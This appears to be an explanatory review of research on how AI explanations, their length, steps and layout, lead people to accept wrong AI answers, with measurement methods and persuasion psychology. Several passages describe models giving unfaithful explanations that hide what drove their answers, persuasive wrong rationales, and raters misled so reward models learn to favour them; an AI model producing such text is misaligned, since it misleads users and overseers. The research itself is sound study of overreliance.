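# How the Length and Number of Steps in AI Explanations Affect Acceptance of Wrong Answers

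## What it means to accept a wrong AI answer, and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually add text to support their answers, such as facts or a derivation. A rationale is any text that supports an AI answer, whatever produced it. People who cannot check an answer themselves have little else to judge it by. Experiments have repeatedly found that people agree with an AI system more often when a rationale accompanies the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers use the term overreliance for following wrong AI advice.

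Most accounts of this result refer only to "explanations", without distinguishing them by length, number of steps, or format (prose or a list). Experimenters who change one of these features tend to change others too. The result also depends on measures that look similar but behave quite differently.

### The standard experiment

The experimenter picks questions that most participants could not answer unaided, prepares an AI answer to each, some right and some wrong, and shows the answer either alone or with a justification. The participant then gives a final answer, or says whether the AI's answer is correct. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They wrote 32 yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?", tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that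 fewer than half of the group got right. They then prompted ChatGPT to justify both the right and the wrong answer to each question. They deleted the justification to make the bare version, so the two versions of a reply differed only in the justification. In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions with the help of replies from "Theta", an invented model, and the experimenters recorded whether each final answer matched Theta's.

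In other designs, participants judge whether the AI's answer is correct. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer, and paid them 25 cents for every answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The study used an even split because, if the AI were nearly always right, someone who accepted everything would do well and every kind of rationale would look harmless. However, this means participants saw many more errors than users of a good model would. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, instead asked participants for the probability that the AI's answer was correct, which gives more information per question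 than a yes or no.

### Presence, length, steps and layout

Presence is whether the reader gets any rationale. Length is the number of words. The number of steps is how many separate inferences or calculations a reader would have to check, and layout is how the content is arranged on the page. In principle, these can vary independently. For example, a 150-word text can contain two steps or nine, and nine steps can be written as one paragraph or as a numbered list.

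In practice, the presence, length and number of steps of an explanation tend to vary together. When Kim and colleagues first put their questions to ChatGPT, the replies ran from 48 to 213 words and differed in their paragraphs and lists, so the researchers had to instruct the model to write one paragraph of at most 180 words. Comparing bare answers with raw chatbot replies therefore varies all these features at once. Even a deliberate test of length can also vary whether there is an explanation at all. Steyvers and colleagues used long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and replies of about nine words that gave the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. The nine-word replies contained no rationale, so only the comparison of short with long explanations tests length itself, and even there the longer text may contain more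 steps.

Layout is easiest to isolate with pictures. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in which some participants got the AI's route as written turn-by-turn directions and others saw it as a red line on the maze. The route was the same, but the line took much less work to check.

### Where the rationale comes from

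A post-hoc explanation is a rationale that a model generates to justify an answer that is already fixed. A reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a reasoning model produces before it answers. Many commercial products show a shortened version, called a trace summary, instead. Palod and colleagues tested all three. Their traces came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that lets users read its trace, and a second model shortened the traces into summaries. A third model wrote the post-hoc explanations, so people in that group read a justification from a system that had not produced the answer.

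Traces and post-hoc explanations are distinguished only by when the text appeared, and either may not give the model's real reasons. Post-hoc explanations often leave out what drove the answer. In the experiments of *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a planted sentence crediting an expert with a wrong option raised the rate at which models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations mentioned the sentence in at most 6.4% of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) presents evidence that traces, too, can justify an answer the model had in effect already settled on. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as support for the claim that the answer is correct, without assuming anything about how the model reached it. That definition is enough for studying acceptance, since the reader has only the text.

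### Acceptance, discrimination and calibration

Wrong-answer acceptance is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept or judge correct. Right-answer acceptance is the same share for right answers. Neither figure means much alone, because a person who accepts every answer scores 100% on both and a person who rejects every answer scores 0% on both, without telling right answers from wrong ones. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination, and it is distinct from how often a person accepts answers.

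Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for people who supervise AI, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. Write H for right-answer acceptance and F for wrong-answer acceptance, and let z turn a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

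d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′, is sensitivity. It is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and about 2 for someone who accepts 84% of the right ones and 16% of the wrong ones. The second, c, is the criterion, which reflects how willing someone is to accept answers in general. It is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one.

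With four wrong answers per person, many people will accept none or all of them, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the count and one to the total, so that none out of four becomes 10%. Researchers also define a hit differently. Berger and colleagues use the term for following right advice, while *Measuring the Human Contribution* uses it for catching an error. Switching conventions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, which can mislead anyone comparing papers.

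When people state the probability that an answer is right, researchers can use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues measure it by sorting judgments into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averaging the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more judgments. Someone who says "55%" about every answer from a system that is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination. If they instead said "99%" about every right answer and "90%" about every wrong one, they would discriminate perfectly but be badly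 calibrated.

### A worked example

Suppose that adding a rationale raises acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and of wrong answers from 50% to 65%. Accuracy here is the share of AI answers that people judge correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one.

| | No rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right-answer acceptance | 60% | 75% |
| Wrong-answer acceptance | 50% | 65% |
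| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.13 | −0.53 |
| Accuracy, if half the AI's answers are right | 55% | 55% |
| Accuracy, if 90% are right | 59% | 71% |

Sensitivity has barely changed, but people accept more answers, both right and wrong. If half the answers are right, accuracy rises 15 points on those and falls 15 points on the wrong ones, so overall accuracy stays at 55%. If 90% are right, the gain applies to far more answers than the loss, and overall accuracy rises 12 points even though people are not much better at spotting errors.

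Whether the shift is harmful depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. Over 1,000 answers from the better system, people accept 135 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so the shift is a net loss only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. With the weaker system, they accept 75 more of each, so the shift is a net loss if accepting a wrong answer is even slightly worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution* therefore defines overreliance as using a criterion for accepting answers that is too lenient for the stakes. The person's own ability also matters. In the model of Berger and colleagues, taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

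Better models may not make the problem go away. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a more capable system's errors are also more convincing and so harder to detect. Such a system would give fewer wrong answers, but people would accept a larger share of them.

### Figures that can conceal overreliance

Overall agreement is the share of all AI answers that people accept. In the example, where half the AI's answers are right, overall agreement rises from 55% to 70%, but that increase could come from accepting more right answers, more wrong answers, or both. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

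Agreement also counts people who already had the same answer as the AI. To separate them from people who followed the AI, studies commonly record a first answer before showing the advice, as did 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. This separates the two groups more cleanly, but it changes the denominator of the overreliance rate. Someone who starts out wrong, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it has overrelied under the older definition but isn't counted under the newer one. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each definition. The 1.7% overreliance rate in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) covers only cases where people were right at first, so it doesn't show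 that people accept few wrong answers. Recording a first answer may also change how people behave, because they tend to stick to what they have said, whereas someone who asks a chatbot an unfamiliar question usually has no first answer to stick to.

Palod and colleagues use another denominator. They define "false trust" as the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. In the example, where half the AI's answers are right, false trust rises only from 45.5% to 46.4% while acceptance of wrong answers rises by 15 percentage points, because people also accept more right answers.

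Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, so self-reported trust does not measure overreliance directly. A person in a hurry, for example, may follow advice without much trusting it. Ratings can also be almost the same for right and wrong answers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants rated how well justified the answers with explanations were, and the scores barely differed between right answers (5.52 out of 7) and wrong ones (5.51).

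Accuracy can stay the same while acceptance of wrong answers rises, as in the earlier example. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found something similar when participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of words. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people who worked alone.

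All of these measures assume that an answer is clearly right or wrong and that a person accepts it at a single moment. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that chatbot use often doesn't fit these assumptions, since a reply may be partly right and a conversation may change someone's mind over many turns.

### When the person judging is a rater

Some people are paid to judge AI answers, and developers train models on their judgments. In human feedback training, raters compare a model's outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer, and then adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied this procedure to language models. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), Christiano and colleagues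 had pioneered it in 2017 on Atari games and robots, and Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up in 2022 for InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes it from training on verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. When raters judge the answers instead, their mistakes enter the training data. If a rater prefers a wrong answer because its rationale is persuasive, the reward model may learn from that choice to give high scores to similar answers that no rater ever sees.

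## Psychological reasons why longer or more detailed explanations might persuade

Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists had proposed several features that could make a text persuasive. These features may explain why a rationale leads a rater to prefer a wrong answer. Most of the experiments concerned character sketches, campus policy or favours between strangers, so each result needs some adapting before it can be used to predict how people respond to AI rationales.

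### Detail that makes a claim hang together

The best-known problem in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. It asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A), and Tversky and Kahneman called a direct violation of this rule the conjunction fallacy. They attributed the error to resemblance. Feminism fits the description of Linda, so the longer statement fits her better than the short one.

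Tversky and Kahneman's problems are closer to an AI rationale when the extra detail supplies a cause. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Students likewise ranked a killing as more likely when the description included a motive. Tversky and Kahneman remark that an attorney who fills in guesses about motive may strengthen a case, although such additions "can only lower probability".

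The amount of detail does not explain these results. In another problem, 58% of students thought a man from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the age given was that of a different, unrelated man. Both versions made two claims in about the same number of words, but the claims were linked only in the first. This predicts that coherence makes AI rationales persuasive, and that length helps only by leaving room for more links.

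The fallacy is less common with some wordings and in some groups. When students chose which statement about Linda to bet on, 56% still chose the conjunction, and 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated it as more probable. Asking how many people fit each description, instead of how probable it is, reduces the effect a good deal. Some psychologists attribute part of the effect to language, since words such as "probable" have several everyday meanings. Tversky and Kahneman had tested one explanation of this kind, that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". When a new group rated each statement separately on a scale, which gives less reason to read it that way, 82% still rated the conjunction higher.

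### Twenty steps and one answer

Under the conjunction rule, a long explanation can be much less likely to be entirely right than any one of its steps. Suppose a derivation has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. (Without independence, it can be anywhere from 60% to 98%.) A reader who finds every step convincing may well feel more than 67% sure of the whole derivation. Tversky and Kahneman note that judging by scenarios favours outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

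But 0.67 is the probability that the whole derivation is right, and the reader usually wants to know about the answer. Write A for "the answer is right" and R for "every step is right". If a faultless derivation always gives a right answer, then:

P(A) = P(R) + P(not R) × P(A, given not R)

A derivation with a mistake in it might still reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. If the chance of making no mistakes is 0.67, the chance of a right answer is then 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.83. When the answer is a ten-digit number, a mistake will nearly always make it wrong, so the chance of a right answer stays close to 0.67.

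Nor does the conjunction rule forbid a reader from becoming more confident after reading a rationale. Let T stand for the text. What the rule requires is:

P(A and R, given T) ≤ P(A, given T)

The rule compares two probabilities held by someone who has already read the text, so it does not limit how far confidence in A may rise between seeing the bare answer and reading T. Someone can give the bare answer a 60% chance and raise this to 80% after reading T without breaking any law of probability, but they would break one if they then gave 85% to "the answer is right and so is every reason for it". An experimenter has to ask for both probabilities to catch that mistake, and the standard experiment asks only about the answer.

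The forecasters are an in-between case, because each of them saw only one of the two statements. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this design rules out the innocent explanation that they read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". But people who read about Poland learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others may not have thought of. The two averages cannot both be right, but the error may lie with the group that did not read about Poland. Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar scenario, an earthquake that causes a flood, as a "reminder" of how the flood could happen, and they keep the word "fallacy" for direct comparisons. A rationale can also remind a reader of something relevant. The pull of a coherent story therefore carries over to AI explanations, and perhaps so does too much faith in long chains, but whether AI explanations produce the fallacy itself would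 need a separate test.

### The number of arguments and their quality

Research on persuasion is more directly relevant to length. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, proposed that people judge a message either by working through its arguments (systematic processing) or by saving effort with a simple rule, such as agreeing with people they like (heuristic processing). Which one they use depends on involvement, meaning how much the judgment matters to them.

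Chaiken gave students either six arguments or two for an unpopular proposal, such as switching the university to trimesters. The arguments came from an administrator who had either praised or insulted undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss the proposal at a later session, which raised their involvement, and the rest expected to discuss something else. On a 15-point scale, the highly involved students moved about 1.7 points further with six arguments than with two. The less involved students moved about 0.8 points further, which was not statistically significant, and they responded more to whether the administrator was likable.

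Chaiken concluded that extra arguments persuade people who attend to the content, but the data support this only weakly. The gap between 1.7 and 0.8 was not statistically significant (p = .24), and across all the students six arguments persuaded more than two. A second experiment compared five arguments from a disliked speaker with one from a liked speaker, so it cannot isolate the effect of the number of arguments.

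Petty and Cacioppo (1984) varied both the number and the quality of arguments. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) report in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. According to the Japanese-language summary *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, participants read a case for a new graduation exam that would start either the next year or in ten years. When the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments affected agreement but their quality did not. When it was a year away, quality mattered, and extra arguments helped a strong case but hurt a weak one.

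The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chaiken did not set out to use weak arguments, so the gain among involved students fits what Petty and Cacioppo found for strong arguments. Among uninvolved readers, Chaiken's 0.8-point difference is at least in the same direction as Petty and Cacioppo's result. In a later chapter, Chaiken listed a message's length and number of arguments among the superficial cues that people use when they make little effort. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, also include the number of arguments among these cues, and add that people differ in how reliable they think such a cue is.

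Two things complicate applying these experiments to AI rationales. An argument counts as "strong" in them if it did well with readers in a pretest, even if it is unsound. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports that the materials also confounded an argument's strength with how favourable its content was. A well-written case for a wrong answer could easily count as strong. A careful reader who cannot verify the facts might then find nine such arguments more convincing than three, just as a careless reader would.

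The other complication is that arguments for a policy are separate, while the steps of a derivation depend on one another. If one of six arguments for trimesters fails, five remain, but one bad step in a derivation can invalidate everything after it. The results on the number of arguments therefore apply better to a list of separate reasons than to a mathematical solution or a reasoning trace. A reader who counts steps as if they were separate arguments would take each added step as more support, even though it is another chance for error.

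### Reasons with nothing in them

If a cue is enough, a reason might not need any content. The copying-machine experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) is usually taken to show this. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard "because I'm in a rush", and others heard "because I have to make copies". The last reason adds no information, since anyone who wants to use a copying machine has copies to make. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information.

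| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Agreed to a large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour, where the experimenter had more pages to copy than the other person, the empty reason had no effect. A proposed explanation is that people automatically agree to a request that comes with a reason, unless agreeing would be inconvenient.

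These percentages come from groups of 15 to 25 people. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that with both kinds of favour combined, the empty reason raised compliance by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. The claim that empty reasons work for small favours but not large ones is based on a difference of 33 points, with a standard error of 19. Both estimates are too uncertain to be good evidence of an effect.

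Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, partially replicated the copying-machine study with different wording and did not reproduce the original result. Folkes found that people did attend to the content of the reason, complying less with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the popular version, in which any reason is enough to get people to comply.

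*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with AI. Thirty people, ten per group, used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody chose it in the group without explanations, while four people chose it in each of the groups given placebic or real explanations. Trust ratings were also similar in these two groups, and mostly higher than in the group without explanations.

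A split as uneven as none against four would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The placebic text also had some content. It told people that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", and some mentioned that promise when they explained their choice. The real explanations included the system's certainty, which all four people who chose the salad in that group gave as their reason. So the study may have measured the effect of confident claims as much as the effect of explanations. The salad was also not a wrong answer, since the mother would accept it if avoiding it affected the result too much.

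In a larger study, people were equally satisfied with an AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty, but they learned more from the useful ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone saw the right answer after each attempt. One group also read a placebic, or empty, explanation, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", and another read a useful one, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. In a later test without help, the average error was 2.5 years after useful explanations, 3.1 after placebic ones and 2.9 after none.

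The study did not test whether people accept wrong answers, because the agent never gave one. Its results are evidence against the strongest version of the placebo idea, because people given placebic explanations were no more satisfied with their practice than people given none.

Other studies suggest that the mere presence of an explanation persuades people in some settings but not in others. Shymanski and colleagues describe two studies of placebic explanations. In one, by Pias and colleagues, the explanations strongly raised agreement with an AI classifier. In the other, by Bingjie Liu, they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022), the presence of an explanation moved people further towards the AI's prediction, but its quality did not necessarily matter. By contrast, *How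 model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations never raised self-reported trust and lowered it for the most accurate of three classifiers. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.

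### Ease of reading and the feeling of understanding

Fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text, and repetition can increase it. In *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, Garcia-Marques and Mackie used repetition to make some people familiar with a message beforehand. Argument strength affected how much attitudes changed among people who were new to the message, but not among those already familiar with it.

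A cue such as length makes people more willing to agree (a change of criterion), whereas familiarity in this experiment made them worse at telling good arguments from bad, which is closer to a loss of discrimination. Chatbots write in a smooth, familiar style whether or not the answer is right. If that style has the same effect as repetition did, readers will miss flaws they would have caught in rougher prose. Fluency does not clearly predict whether longer explanations persuade more, though, because a numbered list may be easier to read than a paragraph, but a long trace full of false starts probably is not.

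An explanation may also leave people feeling that they understand more than they do, which gives them less reason to keep checking. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary, Chromik and colleagues (2021) found this illusion among people who saw inadequate explanations of an AI system's individual decisions, especially people without expertise in the subject. Participants rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on how the system worked.

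Eye tracking gives some support for that last step. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw explanations spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The researchers concluded that the explanation had replaced independent checking. But neither acceptance of the AI's recommendations nor confidence changed significantly, so less checking does not necessarily lead to more agreement.

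### When it is reasonable to be persuaded

So far persuasion has looked like a weakness, but a rationale can be evidence. By Bayes' rule:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text, given a right answer) / P(text, given a wrong answer)

Readers can reason correctly and still accept more wrong answers when they see explanations. Suppose a reader gives a bare answer a 60% chance of being right, and convincing rationales accompany 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A right answer is then 1.5 times as likely as a wrong one to come with a convincing rationale, so seeing one should raise the reader's confidence to 69%. An unconvincing rationale should lower it to 27%. The reader will become more confident in most of the wrong answers, because most of them come with a convincing rationale.

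This defence can be checked, because if a reader's beliefs about rationales are accurate, the rises and falls in confidence must cancel out. In the example, 78% of answers come with a convincing rationale and 22% do not, and average confidence is still 60%. If rationales raise average stated confidence, readers either were too doubtful to begin with or are giving the text too much weight. The check works only for stated probabilities, because acceptance rates can rise without any error in reasoning. Someone who accepts any answer they are more than 65% confident in would accept none of the answers without a rationale and 78% of those with one.

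How strongly a rationale supports an answer depends on where the rationale came from. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the justifications for wrong answers seemed as good as those for right ones, so a convincing rationale was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Participants had no way of knowing this and may have assumed, as people do in ordinary life, that true claims are easier to defend. That assumption sometimes holds. Palod and colleagues found that people who said they could not solve a problem made better judgments when they saw a reasoning trace or a summary than when they saw the answer alone.

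Length is evidence for an answer only if right answers tend to come with longer text than wrong ones. If they tend to come with shorter text, length is evidence against it. Treating longer explanations as stronger has some basis with human writers, because a person who offers nine arguments had to find them, but a language model can easily produce nine for either side. Hard questions may also call for longer answers and produce more mistakes, in which case longer answers would be wrong more often. Some researchers have directly measured the relation between length and correctness in reasoning traces.

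### Three competing predictions

These mechanisms lead to different expectations about what happens when an AI answer gains a short rationale and the rationale then grows.

| Prediction | Adding a short rationale | Making it longer | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| More text persuades | People accept more right and more wrong answers | Both rise again | Little change |
| More text gives more to check | People reject more of the wrong answers | They reject still more | Improves |
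| Only presence matters | People accept more right and more wrong answers | No further change | Little change |

The finding that readers use the number of arguments as a cue supports the prediction that longer explanations persuade more. Petty and Cacioppo found that extra weak arguments made involved readers less persuaded. This supports the prediction that longer explanations give readers more to check, provided that readers can recognise a weak argument. The idea that an explanation persuades merely by being present has the least evidence, and that evidence comes from placebic explanations, which give no real reason.

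Different predictions may hold for different readers. A rater with two minutes per answer may judge a derivation by its length, while a mathematician reading the same text looks for a faulty step. A competing theory holds that persuasion depends on how much effort it takes to check the answer using the rationale, and this effort does not necessarily depend on the rationale's length.

Comparing bare answers with long explanations cannot show whether longer explanations persuade more or whether having any explanation is enough, since acceptance would rise in both cases. Distinguishing the two requires short and long explanations, each attached to both right and wrong answers. Separating length from coherence also requires a comparison like the one with the heart attacks, which keeps the number of claims the same and removes only the links between them.

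## Experiments that add an explanation or leave it out

By 2021, several experiments had found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. These gains appeared only when the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead used an AI about as accurate as their participants. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The AI's advice improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

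Those explanations were either highlighted words or passages written by human experts. Later experiments have mostly tested explanations written by language models, which can now produce a fluent paragraph defending almost any answer.

### Explanations of factual answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 80 crowdworkers, 16 per condition, checked factual claims. Some read a language model's explanation of why a claim was true or false, and others read passages from a search engine. Those who read explanations worked faster than those who read passages and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing them a case for each side reduced this overreliance. No group saw the model's verdict without an explanation, so some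 of the harm may have come from telling people the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues tested answers with and without explanations. When replies had no links to sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People accepted more wrong answers than right ones even without explanations, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people guess wrong.

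The 4.6-point increase for wrong answers is uncertain. Each of the 308 participants saw one reply of each type, so the increase has a standard error of about 3 points if their responses are treated as independent. The increase was larger when the replies had links, from 68.2% to 76.9%. The two increases average 6.7 points, with a standard error of 2.4 points, which is reasonable evidence of an effect.

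Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without an explanation or links, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when the answer came with an explanation. Participants never saw replies to these questions, so the experiment could not measure how often a follow-up question would expose the error in a real conversation.

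### Contradictions and links as warning signs

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Without any explanation, they accepted 73.2%.

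This suggests that readers pay some attention to the content of an explanation. But the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study occurred naturally in the replies to three questions rather than being assigned at random, and people may have found those questions easier for other reasons. The contradictions also offered little protection, since about seven in ten readers still accepted the answer.

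Links were more useful. When there was no explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful or more doubtful.

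Some participants also treated the links as a sign of quality without opening them, and 29 said they had rejected answers because there were no links. The researchers had checked that their links were real and relevant, but this habit is risky outside the experiment because chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not support their answers.

### Explanations for false headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise their rating. To produce "deceptive" explanations, the researchers had GPT-3, an early large language model, complete the sentence "This is false because..." for true headlines and "This is true because..." for false ones.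 "Deceptive" here means that the explanation doesn't match the facts, and a model that had made a mistake could produce the same text.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the effect therefore came from the verdict, which an experiment without a verdict-only group could not have shown.

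Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, although they had not registered this test in advance. If people's first ratings leaned towards the truth, a deceptive explanation had more room to move them than an honest one, so the deceptive text was not necessarily better written.

The researchers also sorted the explanations by whether the verdict would follow if everything in the explanation were true. For false headlines, explanations that failed this test left belief 0.35 points lower than those that passed, about as much as explanations had added on average. For true headlines, failing the test made no significant difference. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline that came with a deceptive explanation. They gave this rating after judging the headline, so the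 explanation may have made them feel well informed.

### Judgments that are hard to check

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied how people use AI advice on a decision that has no answer to look up. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a global health competition, making 3,002 decisions in all. One group worked alone, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a third saw both the recommendation and a written rationale.

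A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Compared with bare recommendations, rationales made evaluators comply more but did not improve their decisions. Evaluators were most likely to go along with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. A version quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) is more negative about rationales, reporting that bare recommendations improve decision quality but rationales "do not, despite inducing higher compliance". iStart adds that evaluators who saw rationales were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

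According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators' decisions counted as wrong when they differed from the judgment of four human experts. An evaluator who backed an unusual project that the experts disliked would count as mistaken even if the project later succeeded. The conference version raises the related concern that rationales may lead evaluators to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

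In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. The researchers knew the true outcomes. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers asked for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" to produce the extremely persuasive explanations, one of which described a 28-year-old manager as "a beacon of success and prosperity".

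People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect, and the increase shrank with the extreme style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones. They treat this finding as exploratory because they had not planned the comparison. It fits the other results and explains how people could follow a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate.

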